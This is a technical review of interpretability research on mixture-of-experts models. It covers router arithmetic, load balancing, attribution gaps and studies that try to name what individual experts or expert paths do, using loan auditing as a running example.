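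For a task like lending, the evidence supports trying readable models first and keeping the blend only if it is better by enough to matter. But the shop sales show that a readable model isn't always as accurate.

### Mixtures with simple gates and experts

Combining several simple models may give enough accuracy when one alone doesn't. Ismail and colleagues built mixtures in which a gate sends each case to a single expert, which is either a linear model or a shallow tree. Training compares each expert's output separately with the right answer, as in the 1991 mixtures by Jacobs and colleagues. Extra terms in the training formula keep every expert in use and make their outputs differ.

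If the gate is linear too, people can write out the whole system as a short program. One such model forecasts electricity use with two experts. The gate calculates a score for each expert from the three previous readings and the experts' recent errors, and the expert with the higher score makes the forecast. One expert gives the three readings weights of −0.05, −0.29 and 1.17, and the other gives them −0.08, −0.23 and 1.13. Anyone reading the program can see that the two experts do almost the same thing.

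These mixtures were competitive in forecasting, where the version with a readable gate had the lowest or joint lowest error in 16 of 27 comparisons. On the credit scores, its error of 3.37 was close to the neural network's 3.32. Shop sales were harder:

- With a readable gate and readable experts, the error was 821 at best, compared with 458 for the neural network.
- With a neural network as the gate, the error fell to 548, but people could no longer read why a case went to a particular expert.
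- When the gate could also send cases to a full neural network, the error fell to 452, but only 43% of cases went to readable experts.

The sales models used 20 experts and 30 features, so a set of linear experts has 600 weights, and a linear gate adds at least 600 more. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may be harder to interpret than a single readable model.

They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Fifteen participants had to say whether a change to the input would raise, lower or not affect the predicted sales. They were right 69% of the time with the mixture's own formula and 42% with Shapley-based explanations of a neural network. Guessing would give about 33%. But the participants were predicting two different models, and the readable one was much less accurate on this task, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the explanations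 rather than the simpler model.

*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) introduces InterpretCC, a system that limits the features each expert receives instead of making the experts simple. It has two versions. In one, a gate picks a few features and passes only those to a neural network. In the other, people sort the features into named groups, each group has its own expert, and the gate picks a few groups. When predicting whether students would pass an online course, the first version used about 10% of the 45 features for each student.

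Across eight data sets, InterpretCC matched or beat an ordinary neural network in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was breast cancer, where picking individual features reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 78.2%. "Matched" means only that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, which is a weak standard, and each result came from just three training runs. In a separate study, 56 teachers rated the feature-picking version 3.78 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.20 and 3.38 for two other readable designs. The ratings show which explanations teachers liked, but not whether they understood the model better.

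Swamy and colleagues deliberately leave the gate as a black box because they think users want to know which features mattered, not why the gate picked them. They say their design allows claims such as "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". This is true only of the expert, because the gate takes every feature as input. A bank's gate could use an applicant's postcode to decide whether the expert receives their savings or their missed payments. The postcode could then determine who gets a loan without appearing in an explanation. A lender would need a readable gate, which Swamy and colleagues note is possible.

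### Language models built from single-purpose experts

Nobody can write out a language model as a short program, so designers have tried to make its experts monosemantic, meaning that each one handles a single kind of input. One approach is to use many more experts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that an image model with 32 experts used the same one for alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 1,024, each expert was much more likely to handle a single kind of image.

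*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) took this much further, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so the model assembles each expert from two parts. Having 512 parts of each kind gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations.

The largest Monet model has 4.1 billion parameters. On eight standard tests it averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size trained on the same 100 billion tokens. With five worked examples in each prompt, the averages were 55.0% and 56.7%. The gap might differ after longer training. In the same comparison, the average for an ordinary mixture of experts rose from 50.2% to 57.1% when its training went from 100 billion to 5,000 billion tokens.

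Park and colleagues support the claim of monosemanticity partly with examples. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", so the experts distinguish meanings, not just spellings. But the "Bay Area" expert also responds strongly to "Water" in the names of water authorities in San Diego and Florida, which makes its label look too narrow. Park and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured the quality of their automatic descriptions.

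When the researchers deleted the experts most associated with Python from a version of the model trained on computer code, the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other programming languages. This shows that the model's Python skills are largely separate from its skills in the other languages, but because the researchers deleted the experts as a group, it doesn't show that each one has a single meaning.

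In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) kept the number of experts small and made the neurons inside them less active. Their model, MoE-X, sets negative neuron values to zero, and its router is more likely to select experts predicted to have few active neurons. They tested it on records of chess games because the board position gives a known right answer for what the neurons should represent.

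One score measured how well the board could be reconstructed from the neurons. MoE-X scored 0.840, an ordinary mixture of experts 0.734 and an undivided model 0.608. Most of the gain over the ordinary mixture came from setting negative values to zero, which reached 0.829 without the special router. A second score measured how well single neurons tracked facts about the board, and there MoE-X barely beat the ordinary mixture, by 0.428 to 0.424.

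Two versions of Monet scored 0.528 and 0.482 on reconstruction, below the undivided model. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence and that the field needs a thorough re-evaluation. Their test used small chess models, and they designed a rival system, so the results don't settle how readable Monet is on ordinary text.

MoE-X seemed to lose little accuracy on ordinary text. The larger version predicted text better than an ordinary mixture on two of four collections and slightly worse on the other two. It beat the undivided GPT-2 on all four, but it used more parameters for each token (555 million against 354 million). To test readability, Yang and colleagues had one language model describe what each neuron responds to and another use the description to predict which passages would activate it. By this measure, the smaller MoE-X was about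 as readable as GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and the larger one was more readable.

The special designs may also be less necessary than their inventors assumed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts in ordinary language models already have the properties these designs are meant to produce.

Both systems are tiny by current standards. The largest MoE-X has eight experts per layer and builds on a 354-million-parameter design, and the largest Monet model is about a 200th of the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open. So these experiments can't show what a developer would give up to have readable experts in a leading model, or whether the experts would stay readable at that size.

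## How a sparse router chooses experts

When an ordinary MoE language model processes a loan file, a router in each MoE layer chooses experts for every token. The choice takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so an auditor with the model's weights can repeat it exactly, but explaining it is much harder.

### One layer, step by step

The router stores a row of numbers for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies each entry in the row by the matching entry of the hidden state and adds up the results. If W is the table of rows and x is the hidden state, the scores are

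s = Wx

Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, 1 and 2, and the layer has four experts but runs only two of them. Suppose also that each expert returns a single number, although real experts return vectors.

| Expert | Row | Score | Output if run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0.49) | 0.98 | −5 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.3 | 2 |

The router keeps the k highest scores, a step known as top-k selection. Here k is 2, so experts 1 and 2 run. It then turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

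gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over the chosen experts j

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.54.

If the second entry of the hidden state rises from 2 to 2.1, expert 3's score rises to 1.03 and overtakes expert 2's. The layer now runs experts 1 and 3, and its output drops to −0.65.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how top-k selection divides all possible hidden states into regions, one for each set of experts. The layer's output changes smoothly within a region and jumps at the border, where the lowest-scoring chosen expert ties with the highest-scoring rejected one. A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts, as in the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 1.4 trillion possible sets.

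Near ties are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.047 to 0.078 between the last chosen score and the next one. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the chosen set can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap, which is 0.01 in our example. Small errors can easily exceed such limits. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), compressing a model's weights to 4 bits changed the top expert for 31% of tokens, even though the router's own weights stayed the same.

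Many of these switches may be harmless. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) found that the gap helped predict whether compression would switch an expert (AUC 0.772), but not whether the switch would do damage (0.490, no better than chance). Our example also exaggerates the jump, because the layer runs only two experts and their outputs differ sharply.

Tran Huu and colleagues removed the jumps by also running any expert that narrowly misses selection, with a weight that fades to zero as its score falls. This meant running about half an extra expert per token on average. In a small language model, it also cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4. But the output can still change steeply near a border, so the choice of experts needs explaining even with this method.

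### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out that the rarely used experts then learn too little and the busy ones become bottlenecks. Developers often add a load-balancing loss to the training formula:

λN Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four equally used experts, the loss is λ × 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = λ. If one expert gets every selection and all the probability, the loss is 4λ. Training reduces this loss along with the model's prediction errors, and a large λ can make the predictions worse.

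DeepSeek-V3 popularised another method, which gives each expert a bias, bᵢ. After every training step, the bias rises by a small amount u if the expert got less than its fair share of tokens, and falls by u if it got more:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(1/N − fᵢ)

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that the bias affects which experts the router selects but not the weights it gives them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses both methods. The model's u starts at 0.001 and shrinks later in training, when routing can become unstable.

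At a rate of 0.001, 50 steps of underuse would add 0.05 to expert 3's score in our example, which is enough for the router to select it. Expert 3 would then process the token because it had been underused during training, a reason unrelated to the loan file.

### What attribution misses

Many attribution methods for neural networks use derivatives, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. For an MoE layer, the derivative has two terms:

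dy/dx = Σ gᵢ (dEᵢ/dx) + Σ Eᵢ (dgᵢ/dx), summed over the chosen experts

The first term covers changes in the experts' outputs and the second covers changes in the gate's weights, but neither covers a change in which experts run. In our example, the second entry of the hidden state has no effect on the scores of experts 1 and 2. If we treat the experts' outputs as fixed, both terms are zero for that entry, so a derivative-based method attributes none of the output to it, even though raising it by 0.1 lowered the output by 2.19.

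Integrated Gradients, a popular method, assigns credit to each part of the input by adding up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. In a smooth model, the credits add up to the whole change in the output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this with 60 questions on OLMoE, a small open MoE model. The median gap between the credits' total and the actual change was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those the model chose for the real input and let only their weights vary, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

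Credits that don't add up can still rank the inputs usefully. In 91% of cases, the score of the model's answer fell faster when Nguyen removed input tokens in order of credit than in random order.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to three experts while a model answered a multiple-choice question, and tried to predict how its preference between two answers would change. Replacing an expert in one layer changes the hidden state, which can lead later routers to choose different experts. On the Qwen3.6 model, a method using derivatives at five points had an average error of 0.0553, and using 20 points barely reduced it. Nearly all of the error came from later layers switching experts. When Xu and colleagues prevented those switches, the error fell to 0.000249, while the replacements still had 91% of their usual average effect.

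They also developed a method that estimates the later switches. It cut the error by 60% or more on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma 4. It currently takes more computation than making the replacement and running the model, so an auditor with full access would do better to run the test.

Holding the routing fixed gives cleaner attributions, but they show only how the chosen experts turned the input into the output, not why the router chose those experts or whether a slightly different input would have brought in others. If a missed payment affected the bank's answer only by changing which expert was used, the explanation would leave it out.

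### Choices that training never compared

The missing derivative also limits what a router can learn. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out how the model's prediction loss, C, responds to the score of expert j:

dC/dsⱼ = gⱼ (dC/dy) · (Eⱼ − y) if expert j ran, and 0 if it didn't

If giving expert 2's output more weight would reduce the loss, training raises its score. Expert 3 didn't run, so its score gets no such signal, even if its output would have helped. Load balancing may make expert 3 run more often, but it doesn't indicate which tokens expert 3 would handle better.

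Yoon and colleagues tested how much the choice of experts matters, using correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the last MoE layer and recorded the probability each set gave to the actual next token. For 79% of tokens, nearly every set gave a high probability, so the choice hardly mattered. For the most difficult 7%, which they call fragile, the router's set gave an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best set they tried.

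That 20-point gap exaggerates the router's failure, because the best of 33 sets, picked using the right answer, will nearly always look good. The rank of the router's choice among those sets is a fairer measure. On fragile tokens, the router's choice ranked first only 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 3% and 30% for a random pick. So on these tokens the router did about as well as a random choice among the high-scoring experts. Three other models showed a similar decline from easy tokens to fragile ones.

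Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last router, about 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the sets that had done better. On problems from two mathematics contests, this slightly raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, for both Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They present this only as evidence that better routes exist inside the trained model. It is unclear how the change helped, because the average probability of the right token in the fragile group fell from 37.5% to 35.0% on the same solutions, although the group itself also changed slightly.

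Training never compared expert 2 with expert 3, but an auditor who asks why the router chose expert 2 may assume that the router learned which was better for this kind of token.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

If the router doesn't compare the experts' merits, its choices still have to follow some pattern. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that they follow the geometry of the hidden states. Because the scores are just Wx, two tokens with similar hidden states, x and x′, must get similar scores:

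‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. Π keeps only the main directions in which the model's hidden states vary, so the first term on the right is the distance between the tokens in those directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch it. The last term covers the remaining directions and is usually small.

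Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in five models and found that similar hidden states got similar router scores. Very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores too, because they can differ in ways that the router's rows don't measure. In their abstract, they call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their results show only that it is sufficient.

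However, similar scores can lead to different experts when two are nearly tied. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

A token's hidden state also depends on the surrounding text. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in everyday text or computer code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

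Load balancing changes which parts of a token's hidden state affect routing. Suppose each hidden state is μ + ξ, where μ is the same for all tokens and ξ varies between them. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others', it would push every token towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove that a router trained only to balance its load learns to make μ add the same amount to every expert's score, so μ doesn't affect which experts are chosen. Features shared by all the tokens in a training batch, such as their subject, might therefore have little effect on routing.

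The proof assumes small scores and leaves out the rest of training, so real models should show the effect only partly. The effect appeared in two models trained with a balancing loss but not in two that used biases instead. The two pairs also differed in training algorithm, though, so the difference in results may not be due to the loss.

The same geometry might give overseers a way to flag unfamiliar inputs. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the words of a text, the router assigned a lower probability to its top expert. Scrambled text is much easier to detect, though, than an unusual but well-written loan application.

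### Three patterns that are hard to read

Wang and colleagues then looked for routing patterns that a person would expect, and found three cases where the expectation failed.

In the first test, researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 math contest questions and compared which experts three MoE models used most when processing each solution. Two solutions to the same question by different models shared about 60% of their main experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different questions by one model. Two solutions to the same question by the same model shared more. This rules out the idea that each problem has its own set of experts, but it is consistent with a simpler explanation, that a writer's style affects routing about as much as the subject does.

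In the second case, the researchers gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as the same concept explained in plain or mathematical language. Paired requests used nearly identical experts while the model read them. Once the model started to answer, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and the prompt gave no indication of which pairs would diverge. The researchers show only three pairs, but an auditor who recorded routing only for the prompt would have missed the difference.

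In the third case, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b while the model read them. The patterns separated as it wrote its answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers are already preparing the model's first words, which hardly vary. In both of their examples, it began its reasoning with "We need to". They found no comparable effect in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. If they are right, people can understand this pattern, but it reflects what the model is about to write rather than the text it is reading.

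### Tracing a score back to earlier layers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, try to find out where a score comes from. The hidden state that reaches a router is a sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Those additions come from the experts and from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. Since a score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, it splits in the same way:

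score = part from the token + parts from attention + parts from earlier experts

For example, expert 1's score of 2.0 might consist of 0.3 from the token, 0.5 from attention and 1.2 from earlier experts. But a part that adds the same amount to every expert's score doesn't affect the choice, so Li and colleagues measure a part's influence by how much its contribution varies across experts.

Li and colleagues applied this to four open models. The token itself strongly influenced routing in the first two layers, but this influence faded quickly. After the first few layers, earlier experts usually had more influence than attention. A few experts affected routing across much of the model. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 activates expert 14 in layer 4, and together they strongly influence the choices from layer 5 onward. Removing expert 9's contribution to later scores changed the ranking of the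 chosen experts in three later layers far more than removing that of any other expert in layer 1.

The split is only approximate because models rescale the hidden state before it reaches the router. Li and colleagues hold the scaling factor fixed, although removing part of the state would change it. Their measure of influence also predicts real changes imperfectly. When they removed the contribution of each expert in layer 1 of OLMoE, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.71 with how much the later rankings changed.

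From a trace like this, an auditor can learn that expert 9 in layer 1 was largely responsible for a choice in layer 10, but not what expert 9 responded to in the loan file. Expert 9 ran because an earlier hidden state scored highly. The router's arithmetic gives that choice exactly, but to explain it, the auditor has to know what the hidden state represented, which researchers can only partly determine using SAEs. Lasy and colleagues used SAE features to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would choose, with a score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. When a language model made predictions from their written explanations of the routing, the explanations scored only 0.49.

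## Whether an expert, or a path of experts, has a job that can be named

A router's choices would be much easier to explain if each expert had one job with a short name. The log for a loan file might then show that a legal expert processed the repayment terms and an arithmetic expert processed the interest. Researchers have used several methods to look for such jobs and reached different conclusions.

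### Experts without subjects

An early study found no obvious sign that a model's experts specialize in subjects such as medicine or law, despite their name. In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI with eight experts in each layer, counted which experts processed text from sources such as scientific papers and computer code. Lasy and colleagues quote their finding: "Surprisingly, we do not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject.

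Lasy and colleagues repeated the count on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they calculated

preference = (source's share of the expert's tokens) / (source's share of all tokens)

If code makes up 10% of the text but 30% of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for code is 3. Most preferences were close to 1, although some experts had a clear preference for code or scientific papers. If the experts were true subject specialists, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

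A count like this can only find jobs that match the labels on the data, and a model may divide its work differently. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a small model to redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. Its error fell from 16.6 with one expert assigned to each category to 15.7 with seven experts and a router that was free to divide up the sketches. Some of the seven experts handled sketches from more than one category, or only some of the sketches in a category. The two extra experts may explain part of the gain, but the result is a reason not to expect a model's divisions to match the categories people use.

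### Single neurons that track one concept

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside the experts. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how well k neurons can detect a concept, such as whether a token is a verb. The method first ranks each neuron j by how much its average value, h, differs between tokens with the concept and tokens without it:

aⱼ = | mean of hⱼ with the concept − mean of hⱼ without it |

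It then trains a simple classifier, the probe, on the top k neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the probe needs 64, the concept is spread over many neurons.

The probe's score is called F1. With P as the share of flagged tokens that really have the concept, and R as the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect probe scores 1.

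Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six undivided ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of program code, and formatting in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. When probes could use only one neuron, the best MoE experts often scored nearly perfectly, while the undivided models did poorly. The gap was smaller when the probes could use more neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than an undivided model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) repeated the test with 20 concepts related to users' preferences and again found a wide gap when probes used one neuron.

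However, the comparison favours MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues tried every layer and every expert and kept the best result. This gave them 16 × 64 = 1,024 chances to find a good neuron in OLMoE but only 32 in the undivided model, one for each layer. The same problem affects the trend with sparsity, since they had 6,144 chances in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 256 in Mixtral.

The other advantage comes from the router. The researchers collected equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but then kept only those the router had sent to the expert. If 90% of the remaining tokens had the concept, a probe that flagged every token would score 0.95. So the results are good evidence that MoE models contain neurons that track single concepts, but they don't show how common such neurons are or how far the router had already separated tokens by concept.

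### Labels from an expert's strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues then tried to name whole experts. Being chosen doesn't mean that an expert has much effect, because its output may be close to zero. They therefore measured the size of what each expert added to the hidden state:

strength = gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

The researchers measured the strength of an expert's output by multiplying the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector. They processed 2 million tokens in passages of 32 tokens and kept the 40 passages in which each expert's output was strongest. A language model read 20 of these, along with the next words that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another model was then given the label and a mix of twenty passages, ten from the expert's remaining 20 and ten from other experts in the same layer, and was asked to pick out the expert's ten.

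Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels scored above 0.8. Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Another completes the jargon of role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks, rather than in broad subjects or in simply processing particular words.

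A label can miss much of what an expert does. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", so the label described it as completing common abbreviations. The same expert also completed words such as "jungle" and "Answers", file paths and web addresses. The label matched no wrong passages but only 30% of the right ones, for a score of 0.46.

Even a label with a high score describes only an expert's strongest outputs. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert processed about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. But both the label and its test came from 40 passages. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words like "and", "of" and "into", and its output tends to be strongest where game terms are likely to follow.

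Herbst and colleagues ran a trigger-and-target test on 30 OLMoE experts to check that the labels reflect what the experts do to the output. A language model used each label to write 20 sentences, each with a trigger word on which the expert should run and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one directly raised the target's score.

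In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. But only eight experts run on each token, so any expert that ran and raised the target's score at all would be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert didn't run in 80% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the experts are selective, because an average OLMoE expert doesn't run on 87.5% of tokens. But the experts ran consistently on their own sentences, and this contrast means the labels can predict some situations in which an expert will run. The test doesn't show what else the expert does.

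### One expert, about eleven topics

Lasy and colleagues looked for everything that leads the router to choose an expert, rather than looking at what the expert does when its output is strongest. They found what they call superposed specialisation, in which an expert specialises in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

They used SAEs to split the hidden state into features, then estimated how much each feature helped an expert qualify for selection. The quantity they examined was the expert's margin:

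mᵢ(x) = sᵢ − (the k-th highest score among the other experts)

An expert runs if its margin is positive. Each feature's effect was estimated as the amount the margin would fall without it, and features were favoured if their effect was larger when the expert ran than when it didn't.

A language model described the 20 best features for each expert, and a program sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A pure specialist's features would all fall into one cluster. If the features were spread at random over 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy

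50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The real averages were 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the last layer of OLMoE. The experts were therefore much closer to a random mixture than to a pure specialist, but they still had some coherence.

Both ends of this scale are somewhat idealized. With 50 clusters, a real specialist in mathematics might have features in several of them. If the clusters differ in size, random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 clusters, so the experts may be even closer to random than they seem.

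Some experts are active for several unrelated subjects. One gpt-oss-20b expert is active for bruises and other injuries, programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic parts such as diodes. Another is active for instructions in the C programming language and for herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be useful, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute to them by spreading the tokens of any one subject over many experts.

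Their method, RouterInterp, writes a longer explanation of each expert, based on 45 features. For each feature, it gives a language model passages where the feature was active, including some where the expert ran and some where it didn't. When a language model used the resulting explanations to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b, they scored 0.49, compared with 0.42 for explanations based on whole passages without SAE features and 0.30 for lists of each expert's 100 most common tokens. On OLMoE, RouterInterp scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34.

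This is a clear improvement, but 0.49 is still low. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages that the scoring model flagged had not gone to the expert. Using 45 features instead of 25 made the average explanation about 90 tokens longer but raised its score by only 0.03. Better SAEs might help, since the features can't capture everything in the hidden state.

Lasy and colleagues also used their own test on Herbst and colleagues' labelling method. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, far below the original score of 0.8. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

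But the two tests were very different. In the original, half the passages were positive, so flagging all of them would score 0.67. In the new test, only 15% were positive, so flagging all of them would score 0.26. The new test also included ordinary passages, not only those with the strongest outputs, and used a stricter scoring model. The drop from 0.8 to 0.31 therefore can't show how much of an expert's work the original labels miss, although it shows that they are poor at predicting when an expert will run.

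### What each expert adds to the output

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that experts may look more specialised if we study what they contribute rather than when they run. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with more than a million features per layer. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the value of an active feature also splits into one part for each expert:

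feature value = Σ gⱼ(x) (w · Eⱼ(x)) + b

Here w and b are the numbers the SAE uses to calculate the feature. If four experts add 6, 2, 1 and 1 to a feature for Java code, the first contributes 60%. Zhuo and colleagues set negative contributions to zero, averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens, and defined an expert as dominating a feature if its share is at least 20%.

Between 85% and 93% of the features had one or two dominant experts. The router giving some experts more weight doesn't fully explain this. In layer 30, the expert with the highest weight on a token had 23% of the total weight on average, while the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions.

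They then had a language model describe the features that each expert in layer 30 dominates. For one expert, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 2% for the other experts. For a geometry expert, the figures were 78% and 2%. Of all 128 experts, the model classed 28 as about computing, 20 as about mathematics and reasoning, and 21 as about the form of the text, such as punctuation. The last group helps explain why the Mixtral count showed so little, since every source contains punctuation.

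Some experts were less specialized. Expert 72, for example, covers both algorithms and exercise, the sort of mixture that Lasy and colleagues would expect. The percentages also count features rather than tokens, so a rare feature for one Java library counts as much as a feature active on every page. An expert could therefore dominate mostly Java features and still process mostly other text.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual neurons in six models. For each type of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese, they picked the 6.25% of a layer's neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject shared only about 35%, so part of this specialisation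 is for format.

These neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also processed other types of text. Some neurons were listed for only one type. For a given type, 13% to 23% of experts had unusually many of the listed neurons, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of them. The router also tended to send that type of text to those experts. An expert can therefore be partly specialized for medicine while also processing other types of text.

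### Paths instead of experts

Ye and colleagues agree that single experts have mixed jobs, but argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through, its expert path, can have a single meaning. Their argument starts by splitting the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't:

x = x_visible + x_blind, where W x_blind = 0

Suppose a router has two experts with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (4, 1, 7). The scores are 4 and 1, and changing the 7 doesn't affect them. The router-visible part of the hidden state is therefore (4, 1, 0), and the router-blind part is (0, 0, 7). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each router has 128 rows and the hidden state has 2,048 entries, so at least 1,920 independent directions don't affect the scores. The chosen experts still process both parts.

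The visible part changes a lot from one layer to the next. Across six models, it predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but in the next layer only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time, which suggests that later routers use information the current one doesn't. Ye and colleagues infer that each router sorts tokens differently, so a sequence of rough sorts can identify something specific. The blind part also predicted the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time, although it can't affect that choice, so something that predicts routing well may play no part in causing it.

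Their clearest example is the colon. They traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the highest-scoring expert in each layer. Colons in Python code, those before a list and those in times such as 09:30 followed visibly different paths, even though the token was the same. But the three uses also come from different kinds of text, so the paths might reflect the difference between code and prose as well as what the colon does.

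Researchers grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b whose top experts matched at every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo, and a third had words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. The researchers describe these groups as typical of thousands.

To test whether the visible part is responsible, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using either the visible or the blind part of the hidden state, then grouped tokens that stayed together from layer 8 to layer 16. Ten tokens from a visible group included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for a blind group. The blind groups were mostly repetitions of a single word, while the visible groups contained different words with related uses. At least 95% of both kinds of group were interpretable, so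 using the visible part did not make the groups easier to interpret. The comparison used these clusters rather than actual expert paths.

Ye and colleagues also found that most information about a token's language is in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This is partly expected, because the blind part is much larger. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56% of experts in a Qwen model and about a quarter in a model called Nemotron had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English. Those figures are averages over all layers, including the first and last, where Ye and colleagues also found more information about language in the visible part. The two findings may therefore be compatible, but language must be relevant to routing in at least some layers.

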